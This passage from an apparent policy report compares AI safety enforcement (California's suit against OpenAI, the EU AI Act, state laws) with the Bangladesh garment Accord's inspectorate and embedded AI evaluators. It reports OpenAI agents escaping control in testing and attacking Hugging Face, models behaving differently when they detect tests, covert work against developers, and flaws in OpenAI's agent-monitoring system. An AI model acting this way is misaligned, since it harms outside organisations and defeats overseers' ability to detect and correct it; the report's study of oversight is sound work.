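| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Required outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
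| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Yes, for staff who handle safety risks | No | Yes, for covered employees |

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its models' attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. It was the first lawsuit by a state specifically over such attacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Neither of the lawsuit's two claims was brought under SB 53.

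Bonta brought the first claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he says OpenAI publicly assured people of strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had been escaping before the attack. OpenAI's voluntary promises serve as evidence for this claim, because a company that promised careful testing and did something else may have deceived the people who relied on it.

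The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in law means conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing could do more damage to companies, public bodies and people online than any benefit to society would justify. The state could win this claim without showing that OpenAI broke a promise, or even that it described its testing in public, if it proved that the testing was dangerous enough.

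International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists what the state wants from the court:

- orders that change OpenAI's conduct;
- the return of money or property that it gained through unfair competition;
- the surrender of profits from any misconduct;
- a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

The orders probably matter most. SB 53 provides only money penalties for breaking a framework, while a judge in this case could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and punish it if it disobeyed. The total from the $2,500 penalties depends on how the court counts violations. The complaint refers to more than 80 times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. Counting each as one violation would bring the total to about $200,000 per defendant, but it could be far higher if the court counted every misleading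 statement to every user separately.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to "single out" one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If other developers had the same problem, that might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it wouldn't rebut the charge that OpenAI had misdescribed them. Bonta may also sue others, since he said in September that his office was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

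No court has ruled on any of this. The 80 occasions come from OpenAI's own reports to the attorney general and aren't 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. The state will have to prove what OpenAI promised, what it did and why the difference would have misled people.

Deception law works best against companies that described their current practice in detail. For example, a company's statement that it tests its models in an isolated environment is either true or false on a given day. Vague promises, like most of those in the White House Accord, are hard to use in a deception case, so the law works worst against companies that only expressed good intentions.

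Other governments are using the same approach. Florida sued OpenAI earlier in 2026, alleging that it had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

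That inquiry has not established any wrongdoing. If it led to a settlement like the commission's with Facebook, the settlement would turn a loose public promise into specific terms that a federal agency could enforce.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers regardless of what they have promised. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (roughly, those that could do large-scale harm across the EU), report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

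A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter write a framework, as they do in California, and send it to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code that summer, xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

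The Commission can take four steps against a developer:

1. It can demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the company complies.
2. If the information is not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through a software connection or by other technical means, including the source code.
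3. It can require the company to comply or to reduce a serious risk, and it can have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers to reduce the risk in a particular way, the Commission can make that offer legally binding.
4. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for breaking the rules, for refusing access to the model or for supplying misleading information.

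This is much closer to a labour inspection than anything in the three American state laws. The regulator chooses the experts and can examine the model itself as well as the company's documents. The fines are also much larger. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

The Commission's power to make an offer binding is particularly useful for voluntary commitments. For example, if a developer under investigation offered to keep a model offline during hacking tests, the Commission could write that offer into a decision, and the developer could no longer withdraw it.

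The Commission can test a model, but its powers don't let officials arrive at a developer's office unannounced, as OSHA's inspectors try to do. The duties apply to models that companies place on the European market, so a model that a developer uses only internally may fall outside them. Several of the 2026 incidents involved models that the companies had not yet released. But California and New York do require summaries of the risks from internal use.

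### Scarce staff, secrecy and slow courts

Regulators need people who can understand the evidence, and New York is only starting to hire them. DIGIT, the office that will run the RAISE Act, appointed its first full-time employee in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Other staff in the Department of Financial Services had already been working on it.

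In November James announced a separate unit to enforce AI laws in court. The unit was still recruiting lawyers at the end of that month, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

New York's most promising source of technical expertise is a new research centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the centre will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. A university may attract researchers who wouldn't apply to work at a financial regulator. But the RAISE Act doesn't oblige developers to give the centre access to unreleased models, so its staff may have to judge a framework without seeing the system it covers.

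All three state laws let companies withhold some information. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and it exempts incident reports and employees' reports from California's public records law. Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat it. SB 53 handles this fairly well. Companies must describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years, so an attorney general who became suspicious in 2028 could still demand to see what a company had redacted in 2026.

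State attorneys general can issue subpoenas and compel testimony before they sue, as Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* explains. These powers are useful but slower than an inspection. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026. When it sued two months later, it complained that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions", so the full extent of the problem was unknown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

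The lawsuit came four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is quick for a case of this size. A trial and appeals could take years, and by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved several times. Courts are better at settling who was responsible than at stopping a dangerous training run already under way. None of the three state laws lets an official order an immediate halt to unsafe training.

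### Federal opposition to state laws

The Trump administration wants a single national standard and has tried to discourage the states from setting their own. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome" national approach, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The order set up a Justice Department task force to bring the challenges and threatened to withhold federal money from states with burdensome rules.

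An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law is invalid, for example because it interferes with trade between states or violates the constitutional protection of free speech. The free-speech argument is a real threat to these laws because they work largely by requiring companies to publish information. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* suggests that the uncertainty alone may lead some states to delay.

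Congress could override the states directly, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict. One federal law could replace three similar state laws without weakening enforcement. It could add inspectors and powers of entry that no state has created, and developers would have one set of deadlines. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the congressional majorities elected in November 2026 have promised to legislate on AI. The danger is that Congress might replace the state laws with only a voluntary scheme.

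Lawsuits for deception would be harder to block. They rely on consumer protection laws that apply to every business, so a federal law aimed only at state AI rules might not affect them.

### The incentive to promise less

When a broken promise can lead to a lawsuit, a careful lawyer will tell the company to promise less. Crowell & Moring advises companies to match their public claims about AI to their documented practices, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives developers similar advice. The advice is good and is what legislators hoped for, but a company can also follow it by weakening its claims, which is usually cheaper than improving its practices.

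SB 53 makes the problem worse in one respect, because its good-faith exception covers honest mistakes in what a company says but not failures to follow its framework. Suppose one developer promises ten demanding tests before every release and completes nine, while another promises two easy tests and completes both. Only the first has broken the law, although it has probably done far more for safety. Because the penalty depends on how serious the violation was, the first developer might pay little, but it would still face the publicity of a lawsuit.

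It is hard to tell how much this has affected companies so far. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 came into force. The law may have influenced that decision, though the reasons Anthropic gave would have applied without it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which suggests that they don't see a legal duty to follow a framework as a serious threat. They may even benefit if it forces a less careful rival to follow its own framework.

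Legislators can reduce the incentive to promise less by setting minimum requirements. SB 53 specifies which subjects a framework must cover, so a developer can't avoid legal risk by leaving out model security altogether, but it doesn't set a minimum for what the developer must promise on each subject. A stronger law could require every developer to state in its framework which tests it will run and what it will do if a model fails them. New York's office can demand more reporting and publication, but its power to demand stronger safeguards is less clear.

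The EU's method is better on this point because the duty to reduce systemic risks applies whether or not a company signs the Code. The nuisance claim against OpenAI has a similar advantage, although a court would have to decide after the event what safe testing required.

A legislature could also waive the penalty the first time a developer missed one of its own targets, if the developer reported the miss promptly and corrected the fault by an agreed date. Companies that hid a failure, repeated it or never met the minimum would still face full penalties.

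## Jointly appointed inspectors in the Bangladesh garment industry

The Bangladesh Accord is a binding contract on factory safety that clothing brands and trade unions signed in May 2013, three weeks after the Rana Plaza building collapsed. It created a joint inspectorate, which inspected more than 1,600 factories.

Unions and campaign groups had proposed a similar contract in 2010, after a fire at the That's It Sportswear factory killed 29 workers. Only the American clothing group PVH and the German retailer Tchibo signed it. Gap negotiated for months and then refused because it did not want binding commitments, according to *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, a summary by Partners for Dignity & Rights, which promotes agreements of this kind.

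The Rana Plaza collapse made it much harder for brands to refuse to sign the Bangladesh Accord. About 40 signed at the start, and the number had reached 220 by July 2015, according to *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history published by the Accord's successor, the International Accord. The labour signatories were two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions.

### The terms of the contract

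The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) is seven pages long, compared with one for the White House Accord. The brands and the unions each choose three members of the steering committee that runs the programme, and the International Labour Organization (ILO) supplies a neutral chair. The committee tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by majority vote.

This committee appoints the chief safety inspector, sets the inspector's pay and reviews the work. The inspector can't also work for a brand, a union or a factory. The committee must not interfere with the inspector's decisions, including when to inspect and when to publish a report, unless there is clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. This rule prevents brands from holding back embarrassing reports and unions from ordering inspections to put pressure on factory owners.

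The brands fund the programme in proportion to the volume of clothing they buy from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. As in the Gujarat experiment, the money goes into a common pool, so no factory pays its own inspector. By 2018 the programme was spending about $11 million a year and had trained 94 engineers, according to *Legal sanction, international organisations and the Bangladesh Accord* (Croucher, Houssart and colleagues, 2018). That was roughly one engineer for every 19 factories. Each OSHA inspector covers far more workplaces, although most of them are much smaller than a garment factory with over a thousand workers.

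### From inspection to repair or lost orders

Suppose a factory sews shirts for a large European retailer that has signed. The retailer first has to put the factory on a list and assign it to one of three groups:

- The first group must account for at least 30% or so of the retailer's production in Bangladesh. These factories get inspections, supervised repairs and fire-safety training.
- The second group consists of other major or long-term suppliers. They get inspections and repairs, and together the first two groups must make up about 65% of production.
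- The third group, mostly occasional suppliers, gets only a limited first inspection. A factory that proves to be high-risk is then treated like one in the second group.

Engineers working for the chief inspector visit the factory. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) lists structural faults found on such visits, including dangerously high stress on columns, roofs without bracing and cracks in the structures supporting floors.

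Within two weeks the inspector sends a report to the factory's managers, its safety committee, any union there, the brands and the steering committee. The public gets the report within six weeks, along with the factory's repair plan if it has one. If workers are in severe and immediate danger, the inspector immediately warns everyone and directs a plan to fix the problem.

The retailer must then require the factory to finish each repair by a fixed date. If the factory has to close for the work, the retailer must also require the owner to keep the workers employed at their regular pay for up to six months. Without that rule, workers would have good reason not to report a cracked column, because they could lose their wages.

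Engineers return to check the repairs, and the inspector can publicly name a factory that is moving too slowly. If the owner still won't cooperate, the retailer must issue a notice and a warning and finally stop buying from the factory. By 2018, almost 10% of the factories covered had entered this process of notices and warnings, according to Croucher and colleagues.

Workers also help with enforcement. Ahlquist and Mosley (2021) recount in *Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives* that, on the morning of the Rana Plaza collapse, factory owners made people go into the building even though workers had told managers they were worried about it. Under the Bangladesh Accord, brands must require their suppliers to let workers refuse, without losing pay, to enter a building they reasonably believe is unsafe. Workers can also complain to the chief inspector in confidence, and they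 fill at least half the seats on each factory's safety committee. By October 2018 the programme had resolved more than 290 safety complaints, though workers who fear dismissal may still hesitate to complain or refuse to enter a building.

### Why factories admit the inspectors

The Bangladesh Accord's binding promises are between the brands and the unions. Factory owners did not sign it, so if an owner refuses to install fire doors, the unions can bring an arbitration claim only against a brand that failed to make the owner install them. The owner admits the inspectors because important customers will otherwise take their orders elsewhere.

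Buyers' leverage gave the inspectors access that would normally depend on a statute, so they needed neither a warrant nor a new law from a parliament where factory owners had influential allies. James, Miles and colleagues (2018), in *Regulating factory safety in the Bangladeshi garment industry*, concluded that private regulation of this kind can have good results even without strong public regulation. The contract still relies on the state in one respect, since courts in a brand's home country can enforce an arbitration award against the brand.

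Inspectors have this kind of access only to factories that supply the signatory brands. Bangladesh has over 7,000 garment factories, and the programme covered between 1,600 and 1,800 of them, employing around half the industry's workers. A factory that sells mostly to other buyers can do without the signatories' business. Even when a brand stops buying, the building stays open and the people inside are no safer, whereas a public regulator with the right powers could close it.

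The brands' willingness to sign is only weak evidence that AI developers would sign a similar contract. The brands agreed to inspections of other companies' premises and could leave much of the repair bill to those companies, whereas a frontier developer would have to open its own offices and systems to inspectors and pay for the corrections itself.

### Two brands taken to arbitration

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI brought claims against two global fashion brands, whose names remain secret. They accused both brands of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and of failing to agree prices or other terms that would let the suppliers afford the work.

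Under the contract, the unions first had to take each complaint to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), one company representative and one union representative investigated each complaint. In the second case, they agreed that the brand had no systematic way of managing repairs until early 2016, but not on what to recommend. The committee's three company members then rejected the complaint, while its three union members supported it. The committee's ILO chair stayed neutral and did not break the tie. The committee also failed to agree on the merits of the first complaint.

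The unions began arbitration against the first brand on 8 July 2016 and against the second on 11 October. Both brands denied the claims and argued that the cases couldn't go ahead because the contract allowed an appeal only from a "decision" of the committee, and a tied committee had not made one.

The tribunal rejected this argument. It found that the contract did not require a decision to take any particular form, and that the committee had investigated the complaints thoroughly before reporting the outcome in writing. The ruling mattered because, if the brands had won, three company representatives could have blocked any claim by voting together, as long as the chair did not take a side.

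The arbitration clause also had large gaps. It did not name a place for the arbitration, an institution to administer it or a governing law for the contract. It referred to a United Nations model law, which is a template for national legislation, instead of a set of rules for running a case. Levine, who had been the tribunal's secretary, and Ambast explain that the parties filled most of these gaps by agreement. Even so, the three arbitrators were not all in place until February 2017, seven months after the first claim, and a less cooperative brand could probably have delayed this much longer. The 2018 version of the contract specified The Hague, the Permanent Court of Arbitration and Dutch law.

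The two sides also disagreed about secrecy. The unions wanted to publish the brands' names and the case documents, while the brands wanted to keep even the existence of the cases secret. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2017) announced the tribunal's compromise, which let the public know that the cases existed and how they were progressing, but not who the brands were. The tribunal based this partly on the contract, under which the programme publishes reports on named factories but keeps secret which brand buys from which factory. The decision was a fair reading of the contract, but it removed much of the reputational pressure on the two brands.

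The unions asked for two kinds of payment, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 3* (2017) sets out. The first was the full estimated cost of all unfinished repairs, which the brands would pay into a protected account. The second was hazard pay for people who had worked in the factories after the repair deadlines passed. For each factory the unions proposed this formula:

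hazard pay = number of employees × days overdue × daily hazard rate

They wanted the daily rate to be at least 30% of regular pay. If that came to $1 per worker per day, a factory with 1,000 workers and repairs 300 days late would cost the brand $300,000. The bill under this formula rises every day, so a brand can't save money by delaying. The tribunal told both sides to argue about the method before anyone calculated an amount.

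The tribunal never had to choose a method, because both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018. The first settled in December 2017 on confidential terms. The second settled in January 2018 and agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). That brand also paid $300,000 into a fund that supports the unions' work on pay and conditions in supply chains. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) formally closed the first case on 17 July, after the brand had met its obligations.

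The $2 million comes to at most about $13,300 per factory. Outsiders can't tell how much of the repair costs this covered, because the estimate by the unions' expert is blacked out in the published documents.

The arbitration claims may have sped up repairs well before they were settled. When the unions filed the second case, every known supplier of that brand had at least one high-risk hazard, such as missing fire doors or sprinklers. One of these factories had completed about half its repairs by October 2016 and more than 90% a year later. The unions credited the arbitration for such progress, which is plausible, although repairs were advancing at other factories too.

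This remedy was also hard to use. The cases took around two years from the first claim to the formal end. The unions had to put down €150,000 in deposits and relied on free work by a large law firm, Covington & Burling, as UNI Global Union (2018) acknowledged. A small Bangladeshi union could hardly have brought such a case by itself. The 2018 contract added mediation as a cheaper step before arbitration. No tribunal ever ruled on whether the brands had broken the contract, so it is still unclear how much a brand must contribute before repairs become "financially feasible" for a supplier, a duty much harder to judge than meeting a repair deadline.

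### What the inspections achieved

By October 2018 the inspectors had found more than 122,000 safety violations, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights. Factories or inspectors had reported by then that about 90% of the hazards from the first round of inspections were corrected, but inspectors had not yet verified some of the repairs that factories reported. The 90% doesn't cover all 122,000 violations, because inspectors found more faults on later visits.

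More than 470 factories, under a third of the total, had corrected every fault. The gap between this figure and the 90% matters because a single remaining fault can kill people. A factory could replace 19 faulty electrical fittings, leave one overloaded column unrepaired and count as 95% complete.

On 31 August 2026 the programme covered 1,759 factories. Its inspectors had carried out 76,000 inspections, and average progress on repairs was 81%. The 2018 figure followed one fixed set of hazards, which factories had had several years to correct. The 2026 average covers all current factories, so it also depends on which ones joined recently and what inspectors have found since 2018. The lower percentage therefore doesn't mean that safety had fallen.

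The method of averaging can also change the result. If one factory has fixed 90 of its 100 faults and another 5 of its 10, counting all the faults together gives 86%, but averaging the two factories' rates gives 70%. To measure a real change since 2018, the programme would need to publish the same calculation for the same factories at both dates.

The best evidence that the inspectors were good at finding hazards is that their engineers found ones that brands' auditors had missed on earlier visits to many of the same factories. James and colleagues' interviewees also widely believed that factories had become much safer. Neither shows how many deaths or injuries the programme prevented. These studies did not compare inspected factories with a matched group of uninspected ones, as the Californian research on workplace inspections did. Accidents also continue in the industry. On 20 September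 2026, a gas cylinder exploded and started a fire at Pretty Composite Textiles, near Dhaka.

### The companies' own programme

Some companies rejected the Bangladesh Accord and in 2013 set up a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It had no union members and no independent chair. Each brand could choose the inspectors for its suppliers, and the companies decided what to report about the results. No union could take a member to arbitration under the Alliance's terms, although the Alliance described them as legally binding.

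Ahlquist and Mosley studied which companies joined each programme. They used US customs records of individual shipments to identify companies that imported clothing from Bangladesh, including those that joined no programme. A study of signatories alone can't explain why other companies stayed out.

Companies were more likely to join one of the programmes if shoppers knew their brand, if they or their parent company were publicly traded, or if they bought a lot from Bangladesh. US-based companies were much less likely to join one, especially the Bangladesh Accord. Only a minority of US clothing imports from Bangladesh could be traced with certainty to members of either programme. The true share may be higher, because customs records don't always show the final buyer.

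These results suggest that companies join because they fear for their reputations. That is a problem for any voluntary contract, since a little-known company with poor suppliers has less reason to sign than a famous one. The results also suggest that demanding terms put some companies off. Those companies may prefer an easier programme that still lets them tell customers they are doing something.

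Croucher and colleagues argue for the Bangladesh Accord because its inspector was independent and its promises were enforceable. They also cite the Clean Clothes Campaign's criticism that the Alliance reported questionable results, though that group had helped to propose the original binding agreement and so wasn't neutral. The argument for the Accord's design is convincing, but without a comparison of accidents under the two programmes, the study doesn't show which one made factories safer.

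It also helped that the unions involved were global federations. Bangladeshi garment workers had weak unions with little legal protection, and the Bangladesh Accord improved this only slightly. The federations had the staff to pursue a case in The Hague, and allied campaign groups could mobilise shoppers. A joint inspectorate for AI would need a party with comparable resources to fill the federations' role.

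### Who paid for the repairs

The brands funded the inspectorate, but the factories were usually responsible for the repairs. The contract required brands to agree terms that made the work affordable. A brand could choose to pay higher prices, lend or invest money, help the factory get outside aid or pay for the renovation directly. The contract set no minimum contribution.

It is unclear how much help the factories received. Croucher and colleagues report that many repairs ran past their deadlines, that brands did not change how they set prices, and that unions and companies disagreed about how much the brands were contributing. In late 2018 hundreds of factories were still months behind schedule. Some owners may have resisted the repairs, but others were under pressure from buyers who demanded both expensive repairs and cheap clothes.

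The contract did offer factories some security. For the first two years, brands had to keep their orders from the main suppliers at or above the previous year's level, as long as the business remained "commercially viable" and the factory met the brands' requirements. This would have reassured an owner considering a loan for a new fire-safety system, but brands still had broad grounds for cutting orders, and a loan could easily last longer than two years.

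Factory owners also had no vote on the steering committee and sat only on an advisory board. This protected the inspectors from the owners whose factories they inspected, but it also let the brands and unions impose large costs on companies that had no say in the contract.

### The government's challenge and the handover

Bangladesh had strong reasons to care who ran the inspections. Clothing made up over 80% of its export earnings, and a foreign-backed body was deciding which factories could keep their best customers. Many factory owners also had close ties to politicians. The government could reasonably object that a national safety system should be accountable to Bangladeshis, even if some of its allies mainly wanted more lenient inspectors.

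The government at first refused an extension beyond 2018, then gave way. Under the 2018 agreement, inspections would continue until 31 May 2021. According to UNI Global Union, they could pass to a national regulator earlier only if the brands, the unions, the factory owners' association, the ILO and the government all agreed that the regulator was ready. But by late 2018 the government's objections were again threatening the programme, and *Development aid and the governance of global value chains* (2020) treats it as having been banned from operating.

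In June 2020 the parties created a Bangladeshi body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, which took over the inspections, training and complaints. Factory owners govern it alongside brands and unions. They may therefore cooperate more willingly, and the inspections have a better chance of lasting. But the owners now share control over the people who inspect their factories, and the unions have to deal with two groups of companies on the governing body instead of one.

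The binding contract between brands and unions remained in force after the handover. Unions can still take action against a brand that breaks its promises, but they now depend on the council's inspectors for much of the evidence. If the council became too lenient, a brand could truthfully cite reports that showed no serious problem.

Khan, Donaghey and Reinecke argue in *Relative Autonomy beyond the State* that private regulation can "temporarily discipline capital" when public regulation is inactive. The word "temporarily" seems right for Bangladesh, where the joint inspectorate lasted about seven years in its original form before the host country gained a larger role.

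### Brands that leave

The 2013 agreement had no clause letting brands withdraw early, but it was due to expire after five years, and each brand then had to decide whether to sign the next one. At first only about 100 brands with some 1,200 factories signed, compared with more than 1,600 factories under the original. The number of brands eventually passed 190. The unions regained most of the lost coverage, but brands can ask for easier terms at every renewal.

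A brand can also escape by buying its clothes in another country. Croucher and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that brands were moving orders to cheaper countries in East Africa and elsewhere in Asia, where safety checks were likely to be looser. They suggest that international agreements covering the whole industry would work better.

The brands and unions have partly done this. In 2021 they replaced the Bangladesh Accord with an International Accord that could cover other countries, and in January 2023 they started a programme in Pakistan. But brands join the Pakistan programme separately, and its first agreement bound them only until 31 December 2025, according to the International Accord. Some brands have left the programme. When a brand leaves, the factories that supply it face less pressure, even if the inspectors have done nothing wrong.

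The current Bangladesh agreement took effect on 1 November 2023 for a first term of three years. The International Accord counted 300 signatories in September 2026 and says the agreement renews automatically for another three years. Automatic renewal should make it a little harder for brands to leave unnoticed. Under the earlier agreements, a brand could leave just by not signing the next one when the old one expired.

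## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI's closest equivalent to the Bangladesh Accord's inspectors is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer for a period with access to internal models, data or staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. Two months later OpenAI reached agreements with four outside groups, and enough of the terms are public to compare them with its promise.

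### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would bring in a team of evaluators whether or not its rivals did the same. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, reports that the team would get desks, badges and access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures. The evaluators could publish their key findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's editorial control, and could reveal any access Anthropic refused them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the plan within hours and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

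Both pledges went far beyond the usual terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's earlier contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research, and any output from an unreleased model during the tests was confidential. One excerpt made the terms of the contract confidential too, so testers could not freely explain the restrictions they had accepted. OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check facts.

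Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why evaluators need to work inside the company. Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release, but a model can do serious damage while only the company is using it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs, and testers can't judge those from the model alone. Models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo argues that testing finished models could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

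### What the evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside testing, responded to the pledges on 18 September with an open letter. More than 100 people signed at first, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least the following:

- Evaluators are independent of the company, with full editorial control, no other significant business with it and no payment that depends on what they find.
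- Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board directly. The company can redact only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
- The company can't retaliate over an unflattering conclusion, and evaluators have funding that would survive one.
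- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The last condition makes Altman's promise much easier to check. "Employee-like access" could mean the access of a new recruit or of the head of research. The Forum's version refers to senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments, so an evaluator who is refused a record can ask whether the company's own assessor could open it.

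The conditions don't require a company to change anything after a bad finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) comes closer to this by warning that evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It gives the same warning about evaluators who lack access or resources.

Apollo proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. A claim like "no model tried to disable its monitoring during internal use" gives the evaluator something definite to look for. But a developer could offer only claims it expects to pass, so the evaluator should have a say in choosing them.

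### The argument over publication

The developers soon wanted more control than their pledges had suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have softened in some of its talks. Anthropic said the sources' description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

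The main worry about outside evaluators was that they would take a developer's secrets to its rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. The worry is reasonable, but staff will speak less freely in front of a colleague, and barring evaluators from working at two developers would worsen the shortage of qualified evaluators. A duty of secrecy like the one on labour inspectors would avoid both problems.

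Deciding what counts as a secret is harder. Details of how a company trained a model may be valuable to a competitor and also essential to judging whether the model is dangerous. If the company alone decides which of these matters more, it can leave an evaluator's finding unchanged but remove the evidence for it.

### Two early visits to OpenAI

OpenAI had already hosted evaluators on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building.

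The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in the system. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report from the exercise, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Keeping the full report private was sensible because it could have helped an attacker, but there was much less reason to hide whether the summary had been redacted.

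The other case was METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that there was so much material that the researchers handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

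METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they admitted that, when drafting and redacting their report, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents. Like a hired auditor, an evaluator that takes no fee has a conflict of interest, because it needs the company to let it back in and may soften a report for that reason.

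### The agreements of 16 November 2026

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. OpenAI linked the agreements to its promise of independent assessment under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

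| Evaluator | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including versions saved during training, with training data and monitoring records | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model and records of its behaviour in that run | One run, with a narrower scope than METR proposed |
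| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | No published results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Help monitor and debug training by analysing models' inner workings | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

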